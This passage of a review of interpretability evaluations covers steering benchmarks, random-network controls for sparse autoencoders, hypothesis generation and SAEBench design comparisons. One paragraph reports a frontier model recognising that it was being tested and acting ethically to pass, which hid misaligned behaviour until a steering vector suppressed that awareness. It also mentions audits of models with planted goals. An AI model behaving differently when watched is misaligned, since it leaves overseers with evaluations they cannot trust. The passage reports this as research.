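The lead over prompting on the 9B model is only 0.045, and the test gives steering methods a small advantage. Researchers can test many steering strengths for each concept and keep the best, while AxBench's prompting baseline has no strength to tune. They could similarly write several prompts for each concept and keep the best.

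The advantage also doesn't extend to every kind of instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte tested formatting rules, some of which specified details such as the number of sections. Gemma-2-9B followed 72% of the rules with their best steering method and 86% with prompting. Combining a prompt with steering raised the rate to 93%.

Newer steering methods rely on much larger added components. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes a steering network for Gemma-2-9B with 255 million trainable parameters, compared with 3,584 for a single vector. *MetaSteer* (2026), which trains one network per model and applies it to new concepts, reports beating AxBench's prompting baseline. That would improve on HyperSteer, which matched prompting only on concepts it was trained on.

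## Comparisons with random models and random features

The benchmarks described so far rank methods against each other. A ranking can't show how much of a score reflects what the model has learned, because every method may benefit from the same irrelevant pattern in the test text. A null control measures this by running the method on something with nothing to find, such as a network with random weights. If a method scores 0.87 on a trained model and 0.85 on a random one, at most 0.02 of the score is evidence of what the model learned in training. The random circuits in MIB served the same purpose.

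*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time indicated that some of its brain regions predicted social emotions. A higher score from another analysis of the same salmon would not have made the finding more credible. According to the paper, techniques including probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

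### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each.

| Version | Weights and inputs |
|---|---|
| Trained | The normal model |
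| Re-randomised | Random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, but with the trained vectors for reading and writing tokens |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before any training |
| Noise control | The trained model, with a new random vector in place of every input token |

In the noise control, a word gets a different vector each time it appears, so no latent can learn to respond to it. In the other four versions, a word always enters the model as the same vector.

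The autoencoders were TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each latent from the passages that activated it most. It was then given passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on this task.

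The curves for the random models were close to those for the trained ones in many settings, and far above the noise control. The paper also lists scores for a few randomly sampled latents from Pythia-6.9B. In layers 0 and 4, four latents from the trained model scored 0.84 to 0.99, while four from the noise control scored 0.46 to 0.57. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random models. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million didn't change the pattern.

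The explanation score also depended little on the autoencoder's quality. On Pythia-1B, the researchers trained a deliberately poor autoencoder, with only twice as many latents as coordinates and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard one, but its latents got similar explanation scores.

### What a random network still carries

A random network can preserve information about its input. In layer 20 of a re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, one latent responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. The token was the same each time, so the latent could respond to it even though the network had learned nothing about the three names.

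A short calculation shows why an autoencoder can still find sparse structure after a random layer. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The result is a sum of equally few directions, now the columns of $WD$. Real layers also have non-linear parts, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. Its outputs were almost as sparse for pure noise as for inputs with sparse structure. Random networks may therefore add some sparsity as well as preserve the sparsity already in the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

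Researchers replying in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* thought the result was better evidence about the scoring than about autoencoders. Latents that respond to a single token are the easiest for a language model to describe, and random networks have plenty of them. Commenters also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had tried a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Bricken and colleagues found some latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature", and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX or code. They couldn't find sensible interpretations for the second group, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the tokens alone provide.

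Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If a share $p_t$ of it falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the random models it stayed low. High-entropy latents usually had poor explanation scores in the random models, but some in the trained model had good scores. One in layer 20 of the trained Pythia-6.9B responded to parts of surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and scored 0.90. An average score over 100 latents does not distinguish this kind of latent from one that responds only to "Stark".

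The first version of the paper suggested that autoencoders give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version concludes more cautiously that high average scores do not by themselves show that latents reflect learned computation, and adds that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones. The entropy results favour this narrower conclusion. They also mean that a paper reporting only an average explanation score gives very little evidence that its latents are worth studying.

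Some other scores do pass a null control. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations, using the image model CLIP and two sets of labelled photographs. Scores based on matching latents to the human labels were much lower without training. One existing score hardly changed on either set, and another failed the control on only one.

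### Random directions inside a trained model

Another control keeps the trained model but makes part of the autoencoder random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained three restricted kinds of autoencoder alongside ordinary ones. In the first, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In the second, the encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn. The third, called soft-frozen, lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at least 0.8.

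They report that these baselines match ordinary autoencoders on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). But no single baseline achieved all three scores, since the probing score comes from a frozen decoder and the RAVEL score from a soft-frozen one. The table gives results for one design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents per token.

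| Restriction | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Decoder cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Decoder frozen, directions drawn to match the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
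| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On RAVEL, a method that changes nothing gets about half the maximum score. The ordinary autoencoder scores about 0.22 above that baseline, while the two with frozen decoders score only about 0.06 above it, so learned directions clearly matter for this test.

The soft-frozen decoder does match the ordinary one on RAVEL, but it is much less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°. If $r$ is the starting direction and $f$ is a feature at right angles to it, training can reach

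$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents can reach a given feature exactly is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out an exact match, but a partial match could easily be enough to change the model's answer. Even with a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction could still have a cosine of 0.31 with the feature. The soft-frozen results do show that an autoencoder can match the ordinary one's RAVEL score with directions that are some way from those it would otherwise have learned.

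The probing result is more damaging. The best single latent from a random encoder has an accuracy of 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Picking the best of 73,728 random latents therefore gives more than 60% of the ordinary autoencoder's lead over guessing. With so many latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. When the probe uses five latents, the absolute gap is wider, with accuracies of 0.849 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.731 for the random encoder.

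Explanation scores also fell when the encoder was random. Only about 30% of the random encoder's latents scored above 0.7, though soft-frozen latents averaged 0.88 against 0.90. These figures come from a single run with 200 latents per autoencoder.

Saying that the baselines as a group "match" ordinary autoencoders is therefore too strong. Across three layers in two models, ordinary autoencoders did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and RAVEL. That count is inflated because some of the baselines had failed to train properly. Against the soft-frozen decoder alone, the difference was significant in only 2 of 12 comparisons. But each comparison used just three random seeds, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

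RAVEL was also uninformative at two of the three layers. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the ordinary autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, about the same as a method that does nothing. A random baseline can match them at these layers because neither separates the attributes.

In all three baselines, the trainable part of the autoencoder can adapt to the random or restricted part. This makes them harder to beat than a completely random autoencoder, and more useful for identifying which part of an autoencoder is responsible for its score. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a judgment of autoencoders, and recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same three baselines.

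### Tests where the features are known

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added together about 20 of them for each example. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as is probably the case in real models. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

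TopK succeeded in the first version, so the task was possible. The other designs found a different set of directions that reconstructed the data fairly well, which is direct evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features. On Gemma, however, TopK's restricted versions were again competitive with the ordinary one, so its success in the first version doesn't show that it solves the problem. The artificial features also occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text.

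Real models come without a list of true features, but for a few tasks researchers know the main variables. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the variables are the name to output (Mary), the repeated name (John) and which of the two comes first. They fitted a dictionary from these labels by averaging. The direction for Mary as the output name is

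$$u_{Mary} = \bar{a}_{Mary} - \bar{a}$$

where $\bar{a}_{Mary}$ is the average activation over sentences in which Mary is the right answer, and $\bar{a}$ is the average over all sentences. To change the answer to Alex, they add $u_{Alex} - u_{Mary}$ to the activation. This dictionary provides an upper reference, as DAS did in the city tests on GPT-2: it indicates roughly how well any dictionary could do, which a random baseline cannot.

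For the autoencoders, they removed one latent and added another. An edit counted as successful if the model then predicted the same next token as when they inserted the real activation from a sentence with the new name. They also measured how much of the original activation the edit removed. Without this check, an autoencoder with one latent for every combination of names and order could pass by replacing the whole activation.

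The original autoencoder design did much worse than the labelled dictionary, while two newer designs, gated and TopK, came close. This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders in any comparison with supervised methods, but the conditions were favourable because Makelov and colleagues trained these autoencoders on sentences from the task itself and set TopK to three active latents, matching the number of variables. The original design did even worse when trained on general text. On a second task, with a 33-million-parameter model and TopK autoencoders trained on general stories, changing up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the labelled dictionary.

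A frozen decoder, included as a control, did significantly worse than the learned one. The fully frozen decoders in the 2026 paper also did much worse on RAVEL, so the two sets of results agree on this point, even though the paper's claim that random baselines match trained autoencoders seems to conflict with it.

Because the variables were known, Makelov and colleagues could also see what the autoencoders had missed. At one attention head in GPT-2, the output name and the repeated name affect the answer about equally. With the best settings, the autoencoders had a recognisable latent for 85% of the output names but only 10% of the repeated names. The directions for the output names were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders found more of the repeated names. A small difference in size can therefore keep an autoencoder from finding a variable the model uses,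 and a test of reconstruction alone would probably not reveal the omission.

### Different seeds, different latents

If autoencoders recovered one true list of features, two training runs should produce nearly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

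On Llama 3 8B, the two autoencoders had about 131,000 latents each and shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, they had about 33,000 each and shared 42%. These figures are far above chance, because random directions in so many dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. But most of the latents in each autoencoder depended on the seed. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

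The unshared latents had lower explanation scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had an explanation score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other autoencoder was unrelated. A single training run therefore misses some features that people would recognise.

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less between runs. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the differences between runs, which is that the model has far more features than the autoencoder has latents, so each run finds a different sample. If that were the reason, larger dictionaries should overlap more, since each would cover more of the features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.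 Older autoencoder designs were more consistent, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries.

Autoencoders trained from different seeds may learn different latents partly because many of their directions stay close to their random starting points. Korznikov and colleagues found that one autoencoder explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, compared with 86% at the end, though at that point most of its directions were still close to where they started. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds.

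Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Because the latents an autoencoder learns depend partly on its seed, studies that match Gemma Scope latents across layers may find more agreement than they would if the seeds differed.

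## Tasks where the concept is not named in advance

Most of the tests so far started from a concept the researchers had chosen, such as baseball or harmful intent. The main defence of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that they are unsupervised and meant to find concepts nobody thought to list, which such tests don't measure. A few studies have now compared SAEs with other methods at finding such concepts. SAEs do better there than on AxBench or the probing tests, but a language model that just reads the data is a serious competitor.

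### The argument for discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, make the argument in detail. By an unknown concept they mean one that the researcher can't name in advance as the answer to a question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Everyone knows what surprise is, but an editor may not know that headlines about surprise get more clicks. The argument goes roughly as follows:

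1. In the tests that SAEs lose, the concept is an input. AxBench and the 113-dataset study both supply it before the method starts.
2. SAEs have known handicaps in those tests: their reconstructions lose information, and at steering their rival, prompting, benefits from chat training.
3. In the tasks where SAEs do well, the concept is an output, for example whatever predicts clicks on a headline.
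4. Probes and steering prompts need a concept to start from, so they are poorly suited to producing a list of candidates. An SAE provides a list that is short enough to search and specific enough to be useful.
5. Mistakes cost less in discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the negative results needn't discourage anyone from using SAEs for discovery.

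A latent with a wrong label was useless in AxBench, but it does less harm in discovery, where it only produces a hypothesis that fails the next check. That check can't reveal concepts that are missing from the dictionary, however, and a single dictionary probably misses many, since autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn largely different latents.

The split between known and unknown concepts is less clear than the argument implies. Rakuten knew exactly which personal details it wanted to find, but SAE probes still beat probes on raw activations. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts too.

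Peng and colleagues also rely heavily on two studies for their positive evidence. One, on generating hypotheses, has the same five authors as the position paper. The other examined a language model's internals as it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, which suggests that the model had planned its rhyme. Interventions on the model supported this, but Peng and colleagues don't mention any attempt to find the same thing with a rival method.

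Probes can't list candidate concepts, but a language model can read a sample of the texts and propose as many as needed. The claim that other methods can't easily list candidates is therefore the weakest step in the argument.

### What predicts clicks, ratings and party

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, tested this with a method called HypotheSAEs. The method starts with texts whose outcomes are known, such as headlines and how many clicks they got. An embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and a small SAE with roughly a thousand latents learns to rebuild these vectors. A regression then predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty adjusted until exactly 20 latents have nonzero weights. Finally, GPT-4o compares texts that activate a latent strongly with texts that activate it weakly and describes the difference,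 for example "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description is a hypothesis about what affects the outcome.

This SAE breaks down embeddings of whole texts rather than the activations of a model being studied. Its success is evidence that sparse dictionaries help analyse data, but it provides little evidence about whether they find the concepts a language model uses in its computations.

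Movva and colleagues also prove that a good description of a predictive latent must itself be predictive. Let $S$ be the gap in average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. If $Z$ means that the latent is active and $\hat{Z}$ that the text fits the description, then

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[Z=0],\,\Pr[\hat{Z}=0])}$$

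Suppose a latent is active on 10% of headlines. Those headlines beat their rivals 62% of the time and the others 48% of the time, so the gap $S(Z)$ is 0.14. A description that also fits 10% of headlines, with a precision and recall of 0.95, must have a gap of at least 0.14 − 0.05/0.9 = 0.08. With a precision and recall of 0.84, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees a positive gap. The SAE descriptions had an average F1 of 0.84, and 14 of the 15 significant hypotheses about headlines had gaps of 0.16 or less. The proof therefore offers little assurance in practice, and the hypotheses have to be tested on new texts.

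For that test, GPT-4o-mini marked which new texts fitted each hypothesis. A regression on all 20 hypotheses then showed how many had a statistically significant effect after controlling for the others. The table gives that count, with the regression's overall predictive accuracy in brackets (AUROC for headlines and speeches, share of variance explained for reviews).

| Method | Headlines: clicks | Yelp reviews: stars | Speeches in Congress: party | Significant, of 60 |
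|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

BERTopic is a topic model that clusters the embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC is the closest to simply reading the data. A language model reads labelled examples, proposes hypotheses, and then proposes new ones based on the examples that the first ones predict incorrectly.

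HypotheSAEs clearly wins on the number of distinct findings, but its lead in prediction is small, and HypoGeniC predicts Yelp ratings slightly better. Movva and colleagues reply that some of HypoGeniC's best hypotheses nearly restate the rating, such as that the reviewer is disappointed with the experience. That seems fair, since it is already obvious that unhappy customers give lower ratings. However, counting distinct findings favors HypotheSAEs, because overlapping hypotheses compete with each other in the regression used for the count, and HypotheSAEs chooses its latents with a similar regression.

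HypoGeniC was also at a disadvantage because it proposed hypotheses with its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs wrote descriptions with the larger GPT-4o. Movva and colleagues report that HypoGeniC still cost $11.02 and took almost ten hours on the speeches, compared with $1.29 and 18 minutes for HypotheSAEs. BERTopic cost $0.19 and took 3 minutes. HypoGeniC was slower and more expensive because it has a language model check its hypotheses against every training example.

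The conference version of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* adds a more controlled comparison that replaces only the SAE's latents. The replacements were raw embedding coordinates, principal components, and the hidden neurons of a network trained to predict the outcome. The best of them produced 30 significant hypotheses out of 60, against 45 for the SAE. The best average F1 of their descriptions was 0.64, against 0.84 for the SAE. So most of the SAE's lead over the rival methods comes from its latents, which are easier to describe accurately. None of the replacements was a partly random autoencoder, so we can't tell how much of this advantage depends on learned directions.

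Three researchers also rated the hypotheses about headlines and speeches. HypotheSAEs produced 23 that were significant, helpful and easy to interpret, and BERTopic came second with 7.

### What other teams found with the same method

Xu, Liu and Ai, who did not help develop HypotheSAEs, built on it in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026). They made pairs of collections of US bill summaries that differed in known ways. For example, the health bills might concern mental health in one collection and the drug industry in the other. The task was to find three such differences, all within social policy, while the collections also differed on other subjects.

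In the scores below, an answer gets 1 point for the same difference, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The last column covers a case where social policy is rare in one of the collections.

| Method | Balanced topics | Social policy rare |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original selection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| SAE, selection within topics | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Language model given topic information | 0.33 | 0.06 |
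| Random baseline | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With balanced topics, the original method does better than the language model on this score. On a second score, which checks whether the hypotheses apply to the right texts, the two are about equal (0.39 and 0.41). When social policy is rare, the original method is hardly better than random. The collections then differ most in their mix of subjects, and the regression picks latents that reflect that mix.

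Xu and colleagues fixed this by subtracting each topic's average from the latents and the outcome before the regression, and giving rare topics more weight. This is easy with an SAE because each latent is already a column of numbers. This result is the best evidence so far that a ready-made list of concepts is valuable. A language model reading examples has no such columns to adjust, and giving it the topic information made little difference.

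The ranking of methods depends heavily on how much work the language model is allowed to do. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, in which a language model proposes hypotheses, writes code to test them and revises them. ExperiGen had the highest accuracy on nine of ten combinations of task and test set, with a relative improvement of 6% to 17% over hypothesis-generation baselines that included HypotheSAEs. Some of its hypotheses depend on how a comment ranks within its discussion thread, which no latent computed from one comment can represent. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more distinct findings, which was the strength of HypotheSAEs.

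Results are more even in topic modelling. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) builds topics from SAE latents instead of word counts. Its topic models perform about as well as older ones on standard benchmarks, and an automated judge rated them clearly better on short or abstract texts.

### Finding patterns in a dataset

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a public SAE with 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B. The method runs each text through Llama and records which latents are active anywhere in the text. The texts can come from any source, including a model whose activations are unavailable.

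One use is to look for properties that tend to occur together for no obvious reason. The method scores each pair of latents by

$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of texts with latent $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share with both. The score is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always appear together. If 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and 20 are full of emojis, including all 10 Croatian ones, the score is log 50 / log 100 = 0.85. The method then drops pairs whose labels have similar meanings, such as "dog" and "pet".

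Jiang and colleagues added 10 texts with an artificial pattern, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. The SAE method recovered the patterns. A language model that read all the texts and listed correlations found them on only some attempts, depending on the order of the texts.

This task suits the SAE because it makes it possible to count about two billion pairs of latents, while a reader has to notice something that appears in 1% of the texts. But the baseline was a single request to a language model, mostly the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash. A stronger but more expensive baseline would be to have a model tag every text and then count the tags.

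The most convincing example comes from real training data, a sample of 10,000 prompts and answers used to train the chat model Tulu-3. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a latent for "hope" in the answers, because many of the mathematical answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to produce this sentence, even on some coding questions, if the question had several parts and mentioned a character. The language-model baseline missed the pattern. A simple count of repeated phrases might have found the sentence, but probably not the kinds of prompt that trigger it.

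### Comparing two models from their answers

Jiang and colleagues also compared different chat models' answers. They found, for example, that Grok-4 asks about or clarifies ambiguities more often than nine other models. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences, on average, than those of two language-model baselines, and cost between an eighth and a half as much.

This advantage disappeared when Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, improved the baseline. In the improved version, a language model compares two answers to the same prompt and lists the differences. Recurring differences are then clustered, and the language model summarises each cluster. Kempf and colleagues also improved the SAE method by letting it see the prompts. They used 1,000 real user prompts to generate hypotheses and 500 others to test them. Neel Nanda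 co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one, so this one is only partly independent.

Kempf and colleagues also changed the scoring to report how often a hypothesis applies separately from how often it is right. Jiang and colleagues had measured how much more often one model shows a behaviour than the other. On that measure, a hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 10 percentage points. A hypothesis that applies to every prompt but is right only 55% of the time gets the same score, although it doesn't reliably tell the models apart.

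The two methods scored about equally on both measures and on how interesting a panel of three language models rated the hypotheses. They differed mainly in the kind of thing they found.

| Models compared | Language model | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter answers, factual errors | Simplified and overconfident advice, promotion of rapid growth strategies |
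| Gemma-2-9B before and after training to assume a female user | Factual errors, not the assumption | Oddities near the end of the text, not the assumption |
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables | More pipe and hyphen characters, more mathematical notation |

Only the language model reported the large drop in the length of Qwen's answers, from about 496 tokens to 68. No latent described the length, which isn't surprising because a latent responds to what a text contains. For most purposes, "uses tables" is also a more useful finding than "uses pipe characters", though the SAE's finer detail could help when the difference is small.

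The Gemma test shows why discovery is hard to score. A judge can check whether a proposed difference is real, but finding out what a method missed requires a planted difference. Both methods missed the one planted here, an assumption about the user's gender. Kempf and colleagues later found that this assumption hardly ever showed in the answers. Both methods looked only at text, so neither had a chance of finding it. An SAE on Gemma's own activations might have found it, and that use is closer to the original purpose of SAEs.

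Audits of models with planted goals are another test of discovery. In one audit, Marks and colleagues found that a semantic search of the training data was a good baseline. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also planted unusual behaviours in models, but left SAEs out of its main results because the SAEs produced too much noise on unrelated prompts.

A better benchmark might measure how quickly people can find problems. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the 113-dataset study's lead authors, suggests that SAEs might beat simple baselines on a test with many interpretability tasks and little time, even though the baselines eventually matched them on spurious correlations.

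### Removing a cue when no labels isolate it

Marks estimates that only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects more value from cases where people know what is wrong but have no data that separates it from what they want. His example, from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a 2024 paper he co-wrote, is a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession, and no labelled example distinguished the two.

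The paper's method, SHIFT, finds which latents the classifier relies on. A person then reads the latents' descriptions and switches off the ones about gender. The method needs no new labels. Marks knows of only one other technique that works under the same conditions, a kind of network that predicts from named concepts.

Deleting gendered words from the biographies, a much simpler method, also worked well on this task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and is now less confident that SHIFT would work on subtler cues. He still thinks the reasoning holds for cues that can't be removed by deleting words. One commenter doubted that such cases would come up often in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. The commenter is surely right about gender and profession, since a language model can cheaply write biographies of female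 professors and male nurses. Marks cares more about separating what a model believes from what it thinks its user believes, and examples that do this would be much harder to collect.

In a similar early success for SAEs, Adam Karvonen and others used latents in 2024 to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) when it generated code. They had few labelled examples and reported better results than the baselines. This is a single case that neither AxBench nor the probing studies repeated. The probing tests with scarce labels were unfavourable to SAEs, but they covered only detection, and the later steering results are more favourable. The regular-expression result could therefore be sound, but it doesn't support the argument about unknown concepts, because the researchers knew from the start what they wanted the model to stop writing.

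## Whether methods have improved from year to year

Whether interpretability is improving depends on what we measure. We can track the best score on a fixed test as new methods come out, how far a method beats the simplest baseline, or whether it helps with a practical task. In the tests described so far, these measures have often moved in different directions.

### Three measures of progress

The table uses results from earlier sections. The lead is the method's score minus the baseline's, so a negative lead means the baseline won.

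| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Earlier lead | Later lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering Gemma-2-9B (layer 20 concepts), supervised methods | 0.630 | 1.120 | −0.445 | +0.045 |
| The same test, SAE latents | 0.191 | 0.546 | −0.884 | −0.529 |
| Detecting places in Manhattan, SAE probes | 0.745 | 0.805 | −0.035 | −0.067 |

Supervised steering improved on both measures, from well below prompting to slightly above it. This small lead may not last, because nobody tried to improve the prompts in the meantime. The SAE score almost tripled, partly because the rerun used a different judge, but it is still only about half the prompting score.

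In the last row, SAE probes gained 0.060 when they could use every token of the text, but the best baseline gained 0.092 from the same change, so the SAE probes' deficit nearly doubled. Looking only at SAE scores would suggest progress, even though the case for choosing the baseline as a classifier became stronger.

Usefulness can improve without any new method. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested, and then chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

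The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. This method is essentially difference-in-means with one example on each side. Difference-in-means scored only 0.239 out of 2 on AxBench, yet this very simple version of it partly solved a real problem with a frontier model. Rakuten likewise found SAE probes useful enough to deploy, although they brought no average gain on 113 public datasets.

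### Successive designs of sparse autoencoder

The most direct evidence on year-to-year progress comes from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. They trained all of them on the same data in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain the results. The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. The table ranks the designs by how well they reconstruct activations when fewer than 100 latents are active. Its dates come from Kantamneni and colleagues.

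| Design | Published | Reconstruction rank |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (updated version) | April 2024 | 7 |
| Gated | May 2024 | 4 |
| TopK | June 2024 | 2 |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | 3 |
| BatchTopK | July 2024 | 1 |
| P-annealing | July 2024 | 6 |
| Matryoshka | December 2024 | 5 |

By this measure, the newest design performed worse than earlier designs. But Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on five of SAEBench's eight metrics at the usual sparsity levels. Karvonen and colleagues concluded that gains on proxy metrics don't reliably improve practical performance.

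Matryoshka autoencoders address a problem called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an ordinary autoencoder with a latent for each concept would have to activate both on a text about pigs. It can activate just one if it instead learns a latent for pigs and another for "mammals except pigs". The second latent then looks like a mammal detector that inexplicably misses pigs. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild the model's activation with a small part of its dictionary of latents, then with a larger part that includes the small one, and so on. The small part has too few latents to cover details, which encourages it to learn broad concepts such as "mammal" without the gaps.

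Proxy and practical scores also diverged as dictionaries grew. Going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved reconstruction and automatic explanation scores but worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka. Researchers who judged the dictionaries only by the usual proxies would have missed this. Karvonen and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed, so the larger dictionaries may have needed more training.

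The results don't all favour newer designs. ReLU, the oldest, did worse than every other design on five of the eight metrics, including reconstruction. But ReLU autoencoders with more than 200 active latents were the best at detecting a concept with a single latent. Matryoshka's advantage in removing unwanted cues also did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think this may be because such a small model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

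### How much of the Matryoshka result survives

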